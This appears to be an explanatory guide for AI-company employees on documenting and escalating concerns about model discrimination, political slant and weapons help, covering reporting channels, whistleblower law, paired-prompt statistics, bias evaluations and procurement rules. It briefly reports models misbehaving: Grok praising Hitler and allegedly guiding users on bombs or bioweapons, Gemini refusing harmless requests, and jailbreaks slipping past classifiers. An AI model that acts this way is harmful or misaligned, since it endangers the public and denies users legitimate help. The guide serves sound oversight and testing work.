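# How Employees of Frontier AI Developers Escalate Concerns About Discrimination, Weapons Help and Political Bias

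## What employees of an AI developer object to, and whom they can tell

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The people who build and test these models sometimes find worrying faults, such as a model treating groups of people unequally, giving real help with a weapon, or favouring one political side. An employee who finds such a fault can rarely stop a release alone and has to persuade someone with more authority, who often has a launch date to meet. This raises the questions of what makes a concern change a release decision and what happens to the employee who reports it.

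In the best-known collective complaint, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a June 2024 open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked for more transparency and better whistleblower protection, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. California has since passed a law that requires certain AI companies to have anonymous reporting channels from the start of 2026, as two whistleblower lawyers explain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

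People who fear that AI could end humanity have received much of the publicity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote a post about this fear that drew over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Discrimination, weapons help and political slant are narrower complaints, because an employee can point to a particular answer from a particular model. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him for raising concerns that its Grok chatbot discriminated against certain racial groups and might guide users on bombs or bioweapons, according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026).

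### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, and may remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Engineers train it further on chosen examples, or reward answers that people prefer and penalise the others. They alternate between this training and testing until the results meet their specification.

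In the fourth stage, the developer joins the model to the other parts of a product, such as a chat window, web access and a filter for harmful requests or answers. ChatGPT, for example, is the product around the model GPT-5. The developer then deploys the product to its own staff, customers or both, and afterwards monitors its use and issues updates.

Before release, developers also test the model for specific harms. Some of this testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make the model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. One Anthropic system card has separate sections for harmful requests, political bias and social bias.

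A test result can change what a company ships. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a tool that let its Claude models operate a computer. Pre-launch tests showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launching it, Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Anthropic does not say there whether the extra work delayed the launch.

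A developer can also change a model that customers or the public already use. The lightest change is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) finds that this method is not foolproof but can make a substantial difference. The developer can also tighten its filters. Anthropic uses separate models, called classifiers, to detect particular violations in conversations. When a classifier detects one, Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt, stop the answer or ban the account. Retraining changes the model itself and takes longer. The most drastic option is to withdraw the model or one of its functions. The company behind Grok, for example, said in January 2026 that it had disabled the creation of sexualised images of real people.

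The light fixes do not reach every user. In the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic reports that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It dealt with this largely through the system prompt on claude.ai and left fixing it in training to future releases. But businesses that use Claude through the API can write their own instructions, and the change to the website's prompt does not affect them. The problem is worse with open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and the developer cannot patch or recall those copies.

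When an employee asks for a delay, a manager can answer that the company will repair the fault after launch. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, resigned over a similar approach. He objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

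### Who notices

The faults an employee notices depend a lot on their role. Data raters label examples and judge which of two answers is better, and their judgements feed into the reward used in post-training. A rater may be the first to see that the rating instructions favour one side of a political question. Post-training engineers see the test scores between rounds, so they are well placed to notice when a round meant to make the model more helpful has also made it less likely to refuse requests for help with weapons.

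Red-teamers may be employees or outside experts, and Anthropic uses both. Safety researchers look for weaknesses common to a whole class of models. When Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team, it said the team would work on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), automated red-teaming, and monitoring for misuse and for models that act against their developers' intentions.

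Trust-and-safety staff enforce the company's rules on users, so they learn what people do with a model after release. Some of that experience is also used in testing. For example, an Anthropic advertisement for a model evaluations job asks for a background in trust and safety, content operations or policy enforcement. Lawyers and compliance officers tend to get involved later, when somebody has written the problem down and the company needs to know whether it has broken a law or one of its own commitments.

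Each person in this chain may see too little to make the case alone. A rater sees individual answers but perhaps no totals, while a lawyer may see only a summary.

### The three harms

Here, a model discriminates if changing only a person's race, sex, religion or similar attribute changes its answer. Suppose a recruiter pastes in the same CV twice, under names that suggest different ethnic groups, and the model recommends an interview for only one. Anthropic runs tests of this kind on questions about jobs and healthcare.

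The measure for weapons help is uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with a model than without it. A model gives almost no uplift by repeating a school textbook on infectious disease, but it may give a great deal by telling an untrained person why their attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen failed and how to correct it. Judging the difference takes specialists, and Anthropic runs its weapons tests with government bodies and private firms.

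For political slant, Anthropic offers a plain example. Asked to defend two opposing positions, a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one and only bullet points for the other. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five forms:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the user's own political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
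- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Refusing more requests is a reasonable defence against weapons help, but it is an awkward fix for political slant because refusals on political questions themselves count as bias. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. An employee who reports a slant may therefore have to persuade others to accept a measure of bias before anyone discusses the result.

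The harms also differ in what the company has promised in advance. Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also studies discrimination, but as one of several "other domains" outside those thresholds. An employee with a weapons finding may therefore be able to show that the model has crossed a published threshold, while one with a discrimination finding has to convince people that the difference in treatment is large enough to act on.

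"Discrimination" can mean bias in a model's outputs or unfair treatment of employees, as when a manager passes over an employee because of her race. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) classes discrimination against employees as "Misconduct" and a model with biased outputs that could cause harm as an "AI Safety Concern", which the company handles by a separate process. A single case can involve both. If a manager demotes an engineer for reporting biased outputs, the demotion is retaliation (harm done to an employee because of a report), which OpenAI also treats as misconduct.

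### Disagreement, escalation and whistleblowing

An engineer might find the gap between the two CVs a week before a release and tell her team lead, who thinks it is too small to matter. OpenAI tells its staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, and asks them to consider whether the decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. That test is fair in principle, but the engineer may not know what more senior staff debated.

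Disagreement of this kind is common and sometimes deep. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, relays an Axios report, based on more than 20 interviews, that executives and rank-and-file researchers at the two companies were split over how fast to develop AI. Some of the experts believed humans could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause training. People can hold either view in good faith without anyone having broken a rule.

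An engineer escalates a concern when she takes it to someone with more authority because her team lead has not resolved it. OpenAI invites employees to do this when discussion has failed to address a safety concern.

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a channel meant for it, inside or outside the company. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making it. Protection can depend as much on what the report alleges as on who receives it. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the main California statute protects workers who report a violation of law to the government or within their own company, but not those who warn of a serious public danger that breaks no law. The engineer's message to her own employer might therefore qualify if she reports that the model's use in hiring violates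 anti-discrimination law, but might not if she writes only that the results trouble her.

### From the manager to the press

An employee with a concern could tell her manager, who is closest to the model and can often order a fix without asking anyone. The safety team is next closest and can judge how serious the fault is. Legal and compliance staff can say whether it breaches a law or a commitment. The chief executive can delay a launch, and the board can overrule the chief executive. Outside the company, she could tell regulators and other public authorities or, furthest from the model, the press and the public.

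Under its policy, OpenAI prefers that staff first raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of research and launches, because the people there know the context. Staff can also go to the compliance team at any time, including anonymously. Compliance can pass a concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a safety committee of the board. Anthropic instead sorts its channels by type of problem, with an emergency system for harmful uses, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its safety framework.

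OpenAI's policy accepts that employees may go straight to an outside authority without telling the company first. It names the federal agency for employment discrimination, the securities regulator, Congress and the California Attorney General, among others. But the policy lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct, and according to its appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances.

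### What an employee can lose

Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. A company's promise not to retaliate may be weaker than it looks, since such policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so, according to AIWI, a group that advises people inside AI companies. AIWI also suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research which found that people who had done so brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But that share could simply reflect how many whistleblowers report internally first. If nine in ten do, they would bring nine-tenths of the cases even if reporting externally were equally risky. The figure does show that reporting internally does not guarantee safety.

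Fear of losing money can discourage employees from objecting as much as fear of losing their jobs. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, on set dates, and employees who leave earlier lose the unvested shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. For an employee with a large grant due to vest in a few weeks, it is tempting to wait until then to object, but the release they are worried about may happen sooner.

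Even vested shares have not always been safe at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try*). According to AIWI, he said this was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

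His refusal did not release him from the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, which forbade him to reveal the company's internal information. Such agreements matter most before a release, when the test results are on the company's own systems and outsiders have no model to check them against. After the release, anyone with an account can paste in the two CVs and compare the answers.

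## Documenting discrimination and political slant in a model

An engineer who submits the same CV under two names and gets different answers has only one pair of results, which her team lead can reasonably dismiss. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a recommendation one day and a rejection the next, even when the name stays the same. Before anyone acts, she needs to show that the difference recurs and that the name causes it.

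When xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025, a single screenshot was enough to prove it. Unequal treatment, which Devin Kim says he reported at xAI, is harder to show because each answer can look sensible on its own. For example, a middling CV may deserve a rejection, and the discrimination becomes visible only when the same CV does better under another name.

### Building a paired-prompt test

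A paired-prompt test changes one feature of a request and compares the answers. The engineer first picks a decision that customers use the model for and that has a countable answer. Answers to "Should we interview this person, yes or no?" are easier to count than answers to "What do you think of this candidate?" The test should also match how customers make that decision. If recruiters mostly ask the model to pick five people out of fifty, a yes-or-no test on single CVs could miss a bias that appears only when the model compares candidates.

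Using CVs from borderline candidates also makes the test more sensitive, because their names can change the model's recommendation. If every candidate is excellent, the model will recommend all of them whatever their names, and the test won't detect any discrimination.

She then changes only the name. A name can suggest age, social class or religion as well as ethnicity, and one name per group would tell her little about the groups. She therefore needs a few dozen names in each, roughly matched for the age they suggest and how common they are. She can check the result by comparing two sets of names from the same group. If the model's responses differ as much between these sets as between the groups, something other than ethnicity is driving the result.

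Next she runs the prompts many times, using the real product's settings and system prompt. Each run needs a fresh conversation so that one answer cannot influence the next. She should fix the number of runs beforehand, because if she keeps sampling until the gap looks big, she will sometimes find a gap in a fair model.

Then somebody has to score the answers. An answer like "Promising, though I would like to see more experience" may or may not count as a recommendation, and a scorer who knows the candidate's name can be influenced by it without noticing. The engineer therefore removes the names and shuffles the answers before anyone scores them. She should do the same if another model scores them, since it may share the bias under test. A second person can score a sample to show how much the result depends on the scorer.

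### How large a gap can chance produce?

Take an invented result. The model recommends 30% of applications under one set of names and 22% under the other. The gap is eight percentage points and the ratio of the two rates is 0.73. The usual check for chance is a z-score:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers in each group, and p is the rate over both groups together, which is 26% in this case. The bottom of the fraction is roughly the gap that chance produces when the name has no effect. Researchers usually start to doubt chance when z passes about 2. The same two rates mean very different things at different sample sizes:

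| Answers per group | z | How often chance alone gives a gap this large | Plausible range for the true gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | about 1 time in 5 | −4 to +20 points |
| 250 | 2.0 | about 1 time in 25 | 0 to 16 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | about 1 time in 20,000 | 4 to 12 points |

The team lead is right that, with 100 answers per group, chance could explain the gap. But the same results are also compatible with a true gap of 20 points, so they do not show that the model treats the groups equally. A manager who says "we tested it and found no significant difference" may have run too small a test. The engineer needs about 470 answers per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap as large as the one observed.

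The table assumes that the samples are independent. An engineer who runs 20 CVs 50 times each under each set of names would have 1,000 answers per group, but she would mostly have learned about those 20 CVs. It is safer to calculate the gap for each CV and treat the results as 20 observations. If the gaps averaged eight points with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would be about 4.5 points and z would fall from 4.1 to 1.8.

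Using the same CVs in both groups can also strengthen a small test. Suppose she runs 100 CVs once under each name. The model recommends 20 of them both times, rejects 68 both times, and recommends ten only under the first name and two only under the second. The rates are again 30% and 22%. The 88 CVs that got the same answer twice provide no evidence about the direction of any bias, so the test depends on the ten-to-two split among the other 12. If the name had no effect, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 26 tries. This makes the difference in rates much more convincing than it would be with two unrelated samples of 100.

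Finally, she varies the prompt, for example by asking for a score out of ten, changing the job, or having the model give its reasons before its decision. If the gap persists, it is probably not a quirk of one prompt. But each new comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, and 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about one even if the model were fair. She should report every comparison, including those that showed nothing, because her manager will doubt her findings if he later discovers that she left some out. She should also repeat the most striking comparison on fresh CVs.

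A result that passes these checks supports the fairly strong claim that, in this setting, changing the name changes what the model recommends. It does not show that any real applicant lost a job, since a recruiter may ignore the model's advice. The engineer can still make the size of the gap clear to a manager by explaining that eight points means 80 fewer recommendations for every thousand applicants.

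### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has a rule of thumb for gaps like this, called the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies set out in guidelines in 1978. If the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure appears to work against that group. The invented result of 0.73 is below that threshold.

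This ratio is useful in a report because lawyers and compliance staff are likely to recognise it, but it is crude. It is 0.73 whether the engineer has 100 answers per group or 1,000, although the guidelines allow agencies to discount a gap that rests on small numbers. It also gives odd results when selection rates are very low or very high. Rates of 3% and 2% fail the test with a gap of one point, while rates of 90% and 74% pass with a gap of 16. And if she counts rejections instead, the same result becomes 70% against 78%, a ratio of 0.90, which looks harmless.

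The four-fifths rule is also a poor fit for paired-prompt tests. It deals with real applicants, whose qualifications differ, so some gap between groups may have an innocent explanation. In a paired-prompt test the qualifications are identical, so a ratio of 0.9 would satisfy the rule but still mean that the model marked people down for their names. An employer who knowingly rejected someone because of race could not use the 20% allowance as a defense. A manager who thinks a ratio above 0.8 shows that the model is fine has misunderstood the threshold.

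The rule also applies to an employer's selection procedure, and the employer is usually the developer's customer rather than the developer itself. The developer has some commercial reason to take the finding seriously, because a customer that relies on the model could face a complaint, but people inside the developer can also treat the matter as somebody else's problem.

### Measuring political slant

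A test for political slant can use the same design, varying the political side instead of the name. The results are harder to score, because an interview recommendation is a yes or a no, while two essays on gun control can differ in length, warmth, quality of evidence and number of caveats.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large test of this kind in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the main US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the role of the border, the charged liberal one refers to racist militarisation, and the charged conservative one refers to an invasion. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers for the five forms of bias that OpenAI had defined, from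 0 to 1, where lower is better.

The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, with the most on charged liberal questions. In biased answers, the model usually gave political opinions as its own, covered one side more fully or echoed the user's heated language, and it rarely refused to answer.

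These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so nobody outside the company can say how bad 0.1 is. The charged liberal and conservative prompts do not match exactly, and stronger wording on one side could explain part of the difference between their scores. One of the tested models was also the grader. OpenAI also left out answers that draw on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce its own slant.

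OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. An employee who reports a slant may well be quoted the smaller figure, and she should ask what it is a percentage of.

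To test models for political slant, Anthropic sent each one 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, asking for essays, stories, jokes and analysis from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly on even-handedness, meaning whether the model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic treats as roughly level. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

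Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals, which invites suspicion, so it took several steps to address this. One was to have GPT-5 grade a subsample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This suggests the grading is consistent, although two models trained on similar text could agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, and that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

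The test's set-up is a bigger worry than its grader. Anthropic ran its Claude models with the claude.ai system prompt, which it had recently updated with instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. Anthropic used the system prompts that were publicly available and acknowledges that they can noticeably change the scores. GPT-5's score of 89% may therefore be a poor measure of how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary use, though Gemini scored highest without a system prompt. The test also covers mainly US politics. It scores one answer to one short prompt, so it would miss a model that drifts towards the user's side over a long conversation.

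Anthropic corrected one of its figures eleven days after publication, raising the share of answers in which Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. To catch such errors, an employee can ask a colleague to rerun her numbers before she sends them to anyone senior.

The two tests can also give different results for the same model, because OpenAI judges each answer against a standard while Anthropic compares two answers with each other. A model that told liberals and conservatives alike that their question was loaded would do badly on OpenAI's test because it dismisses the user's viewpoint, but it could do well on Anthropic's if it then helped both sides equally.

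Earlier in 2025, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors independently studied how users perceive the answers of popular models. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant on contentious topics, and that many models can be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trust. The study does not contradict the companies' scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it came out before those models and measured perceived slant, which readers can see even in a correct answer. But since Democrats also saw a leftward slant, it is hard to attribute the whole effect to Republicans' irritation with the answers.

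All these figures describe models from 2025, so an employee would have to run the tests again on a new model. Anthropic has made that fairly easy by publishing its prompts and grading instructions. The most persuasive comparison is often with the company's own previous model. People can disagree about whether a score of 94% for even-handedness is good, but if the previous model scored 97% on the same prompts and the difference holds up on a rerun, the employee can say that the new model does worse on this test, and perhaps which round of post-training caused the decline.

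### What counts as neutral?

People disagree about what these tests should count as politically neutral, and better statistics cannot resolve that disagreement. Calling a model neutral can mean at least three things: that it treats both sides equally, that it reflects public opinion, or that it tells the truth even when the truth favours one side.

Equal treatment lets the developer avoid deciding who is right. A few hundred people at an AI company have no mandate to settle a country's arguments, and an assistant that argues slightly better for one party could do so in millions of conversations. Anthropic similarly says that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it argues more persuasively for one side. Equal treatment is also easy to check, since anyone can swap the sides in a prompt and compare the responses. But somebody still has to choose the two sides, and some questions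 have more than two sides, or only one.

Employees can compare a model's answers with public opinion, which the developer does not control. If 80% of people hold one view and 5% hold another, an answer that gives the two views equal space exaggerates support for the smaller group. A survey can show where the public stands without relying on the instincts of employees, who may all live in the same city and vote the same way. Hall's study takes a somewhat similar approach by letting users from both parties judge the slant. But majorities are sometimes wrong about facts, and a model with users in a hundred countries has no single public to match.

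People mostly ask a model questions to get accurate answers. A model that always takes the midpoint between two sides misleads them about the evidence, and it favors the side with the more extreme claim, because that claim pulls the midpoint toward it. This argument is strong for questions that evidence can answer but much weaker for questions of value, and someone at the company still has to decide which questions are which.

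Suppose a model is asked whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming, and a quarter of the public thinks the causes are mainly natural. If the model says yes and sets out the evidence, its answer is accurate but fails a strict test of equal treatment, because the other view gets a sentence at most. If it writes one paragraph for each view, it treats them equally but misstates the science. That answer also doesn't match public opinion, since it gives half the space to a view held by a quarter of the public.

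Accurate answers do not always favour the same political side. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and a plain statement of this in a model's output will annoy some environmentalists. Evidence can help to estimate how much revenue a higher tax rate on the rich would raise, but it cannot settle whether the higher rate is fair. For questions of fairness like this one, equal treatment looks like the best of the three standards.

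In practice, developers mix the standards. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That seems a sensible compromise, but people who disagree about the politics are likely to disagree about whether a consensus exists too.

An employee should therefore say which standard she is using. "The model refused 12% of requests for a conservative essay and 3% of requests for the matching liberal essay" (the figures are invented) is more effective than "The model is politically biased", because a manager could defend the gap only by explaining it.

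### When leadership chose the behaviour

Few people at a company would defend a model that marks down CVs because of a name, but a political slant may be what leadership asked for. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude in training for showing certain character traits, including respect for traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. One employee might call that a tilt to the right, and another might call it overdue. An employee who objects to the trait is objecting to a decision, and paired prompts can't show that the decision was wrong.

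An employee can compare the model's behaviour with the company's published standards for it, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours. If the model departs from the standard, she is reporting a defect and can ask for a fix, but if it follows the standard, she is disagreeing with a policy. Her position changes again if internal instructions contradict the public document. An instruction to favour one side, in a system prompt or a rating guide, is much stronger evidence than a gap in scores because it shows intent.

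Google's Gemini image generator shows how a deliberate choice can produce unwanted results. In February 2024, Google switched off the tool's ability to create images of people, three weeks after launching it. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" after the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures.

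Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players would probably not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range makes no sense, such as ones about a particular historical setting. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

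The original aim was reasonable, and it addressed a form of the discrimination that the CV test is meant to detect. An employee who complained before launch that the tool showed too much variety would have sounded opposed to that aim. She would have done better to accept the aim and test where the tool failed. A few dozen historical prompts would probably have exposed the inaccurate images. To test the refusals, she could have changed one word in a request, such as "Black" to "white", and compared how often the model complied.

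Raghavan does not say whether any employee raised the problem before the launch. He thanks users for their feedback and promises extensive testing before the feature returns. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a note that "the bar is high for us", according to Allyn (2024). The episode suggests that public embarrassment can make a company act within days, but this is little help to someone trying to prevent the problem.

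### Political bias as a contract term

Political slant in a model can cost its developer sales to the US government. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. This description closely resembles the complaints about Gemini.

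The order covers only government purchases. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, but they can satisfy this principle by disclosing material such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A hidden slant is therefore a bigger problem for the company than a disclosed one. If an employee finds an undisclosed instruction to favour one side, both the sales team and the lawyers will want to know. The order creates no rights that she could enforce in court, and whether the law protects her for reporting the instruction is a separate question.

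*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office in December 2025, explains how agencies must apply the order. They must ask every vendor for its usage policy, a model or system card, user guides and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the vendor's bias evaluations and methods, such as paired prompts on political topics. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

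Customers may now ask to see a paired-prompt test, which should make it easier for an employee to get time and computing power to run one. But the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves, which Hickok (2026) criticises. A company that chooses the prompts, the grader and the threshold has plenty of room to produce a good score.

Agencies have since turned the guidance into contract language, with difficulty. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, dropped most of the wording on "unbiased AI principles" from its new clause after two rounds of comments. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica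 Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and in contracts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and an engineer who had to test for it presumably would not know either.

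The Pentagon kept more of the original language. It issued contract templates for both principles on 20 October 2026 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), though its branches can adapt the wording to each purchase. The templates require a contractor to respond within 15 business days of the department's written notice that an output may break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

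Since 19 October, the GSA clause has required contractors to tell the government within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of a material violation, as MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains. Lawyers will have to work out whether an engineer's memo gives the company that knowledge. If it might, a well-documented finding becomes harder to ignore, but a nervous manager also has a reason to prefer that nobody writes it down.

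The rules could also work against people who test for discrimination. When the GSA published an earlier draft in March 2026, the law firm Baker Botts warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideological content. The milder final clause makes this less likely, but the executive order still counts both "unconscious bias" and "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as part of the DEI it opposes. The engineer with the CVs can avoid most of this trouble by writing that identical applications got different recommendations when only the name changed. This describes discrimination in the order's own terms, without saying that the model has an unconscious bias, a concept the order directs agencies to avoid.

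## Documenting help with weapons

An employee who thinks a model helps with weapons has three things to check: whether the model refuses the request, whether its answer is correct and detailed enough to use, and whether the answer helps someone more than a web search would. A model that gives wrong instructions has failed to refuse but may not have helped anyone. A warning like Devin Kim's, that Grok might guide users on bombs or bioweapons, could be about any of the three, and each needs different evidence.

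### Does the model refuse?

Testers send the model hazardous requests and count the refusals. They also send harmless requests on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the hazardous ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, does both with 542 prompts. It sorts them into topics it wants restricted, topics suitable for verified researchers, and ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about.

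Scores can also shift after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. An employee should therefore record the date, the exact model version and which safeguards were running. Otherwise, a colleague who repeats the test a week later may get only refusals and conclude that the employee made a mistake.

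Her manager will probably ask about the downsides of stricter refusals. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples, which its predecessor and several open-weight models answered. This is only one prompt, but researchers who are refused can switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

Testing only the finished product can miss a fault. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has two layers of protection, refusal training and classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of one set of hazardous requests. Earlier models had refused all of them. With the full safeguards on, every version refused everything. The fault still mattered, because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers and OpenAI might switch them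 off for trusted customers. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers, and released the model on 17 November.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a tester sends 300 hazardous requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

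p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 tests, p is about 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful answers over a million such requests. The true number may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that.

| Independent tests | Harmful answers found | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
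| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 16,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 100 |

As with the repeated CVs, 30 requests, each worded ten ways, give 300 answers but may provide little more evidence than the first row of the table. People who want a weapon also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

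A manager can fairly reply that the product may never receive a million hazardous requests. If the company estimates from its logs that it receives 2,000 a year, a 1% failure rate means 20 harmful answers a year, and one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. The employee should therefore estimate how many such requests the product receives and state what kind of request her failure rate applies to.

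Finding a failure is much more informative than finding none. One harmful answer, once a specialist has confirmed it, proves that the model can fail, whereas one pair of CVs proves very little about discrimination. But one harmful answer does not show how often the model fails, which the manager will want to know next.

### Is the answer any good?

Specialists have to judge a model's answers, because a confident answer full of technical terms can look dangerous to an engineer even when a virologist would find it useless. Developers also use question sets with known answers. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in experiments. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In a separate study, novices using language models scored 28%, while the latest models scored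 55% to 61% on their own. Newer models may explain part of that gap, but a novice also has to know what to ask and which answers to believe.

A model's score depends on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 70 right. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong, 86% if the tester leaves them out and 90% if they count as right. SecureBio leaves them out. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts them as right, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide.

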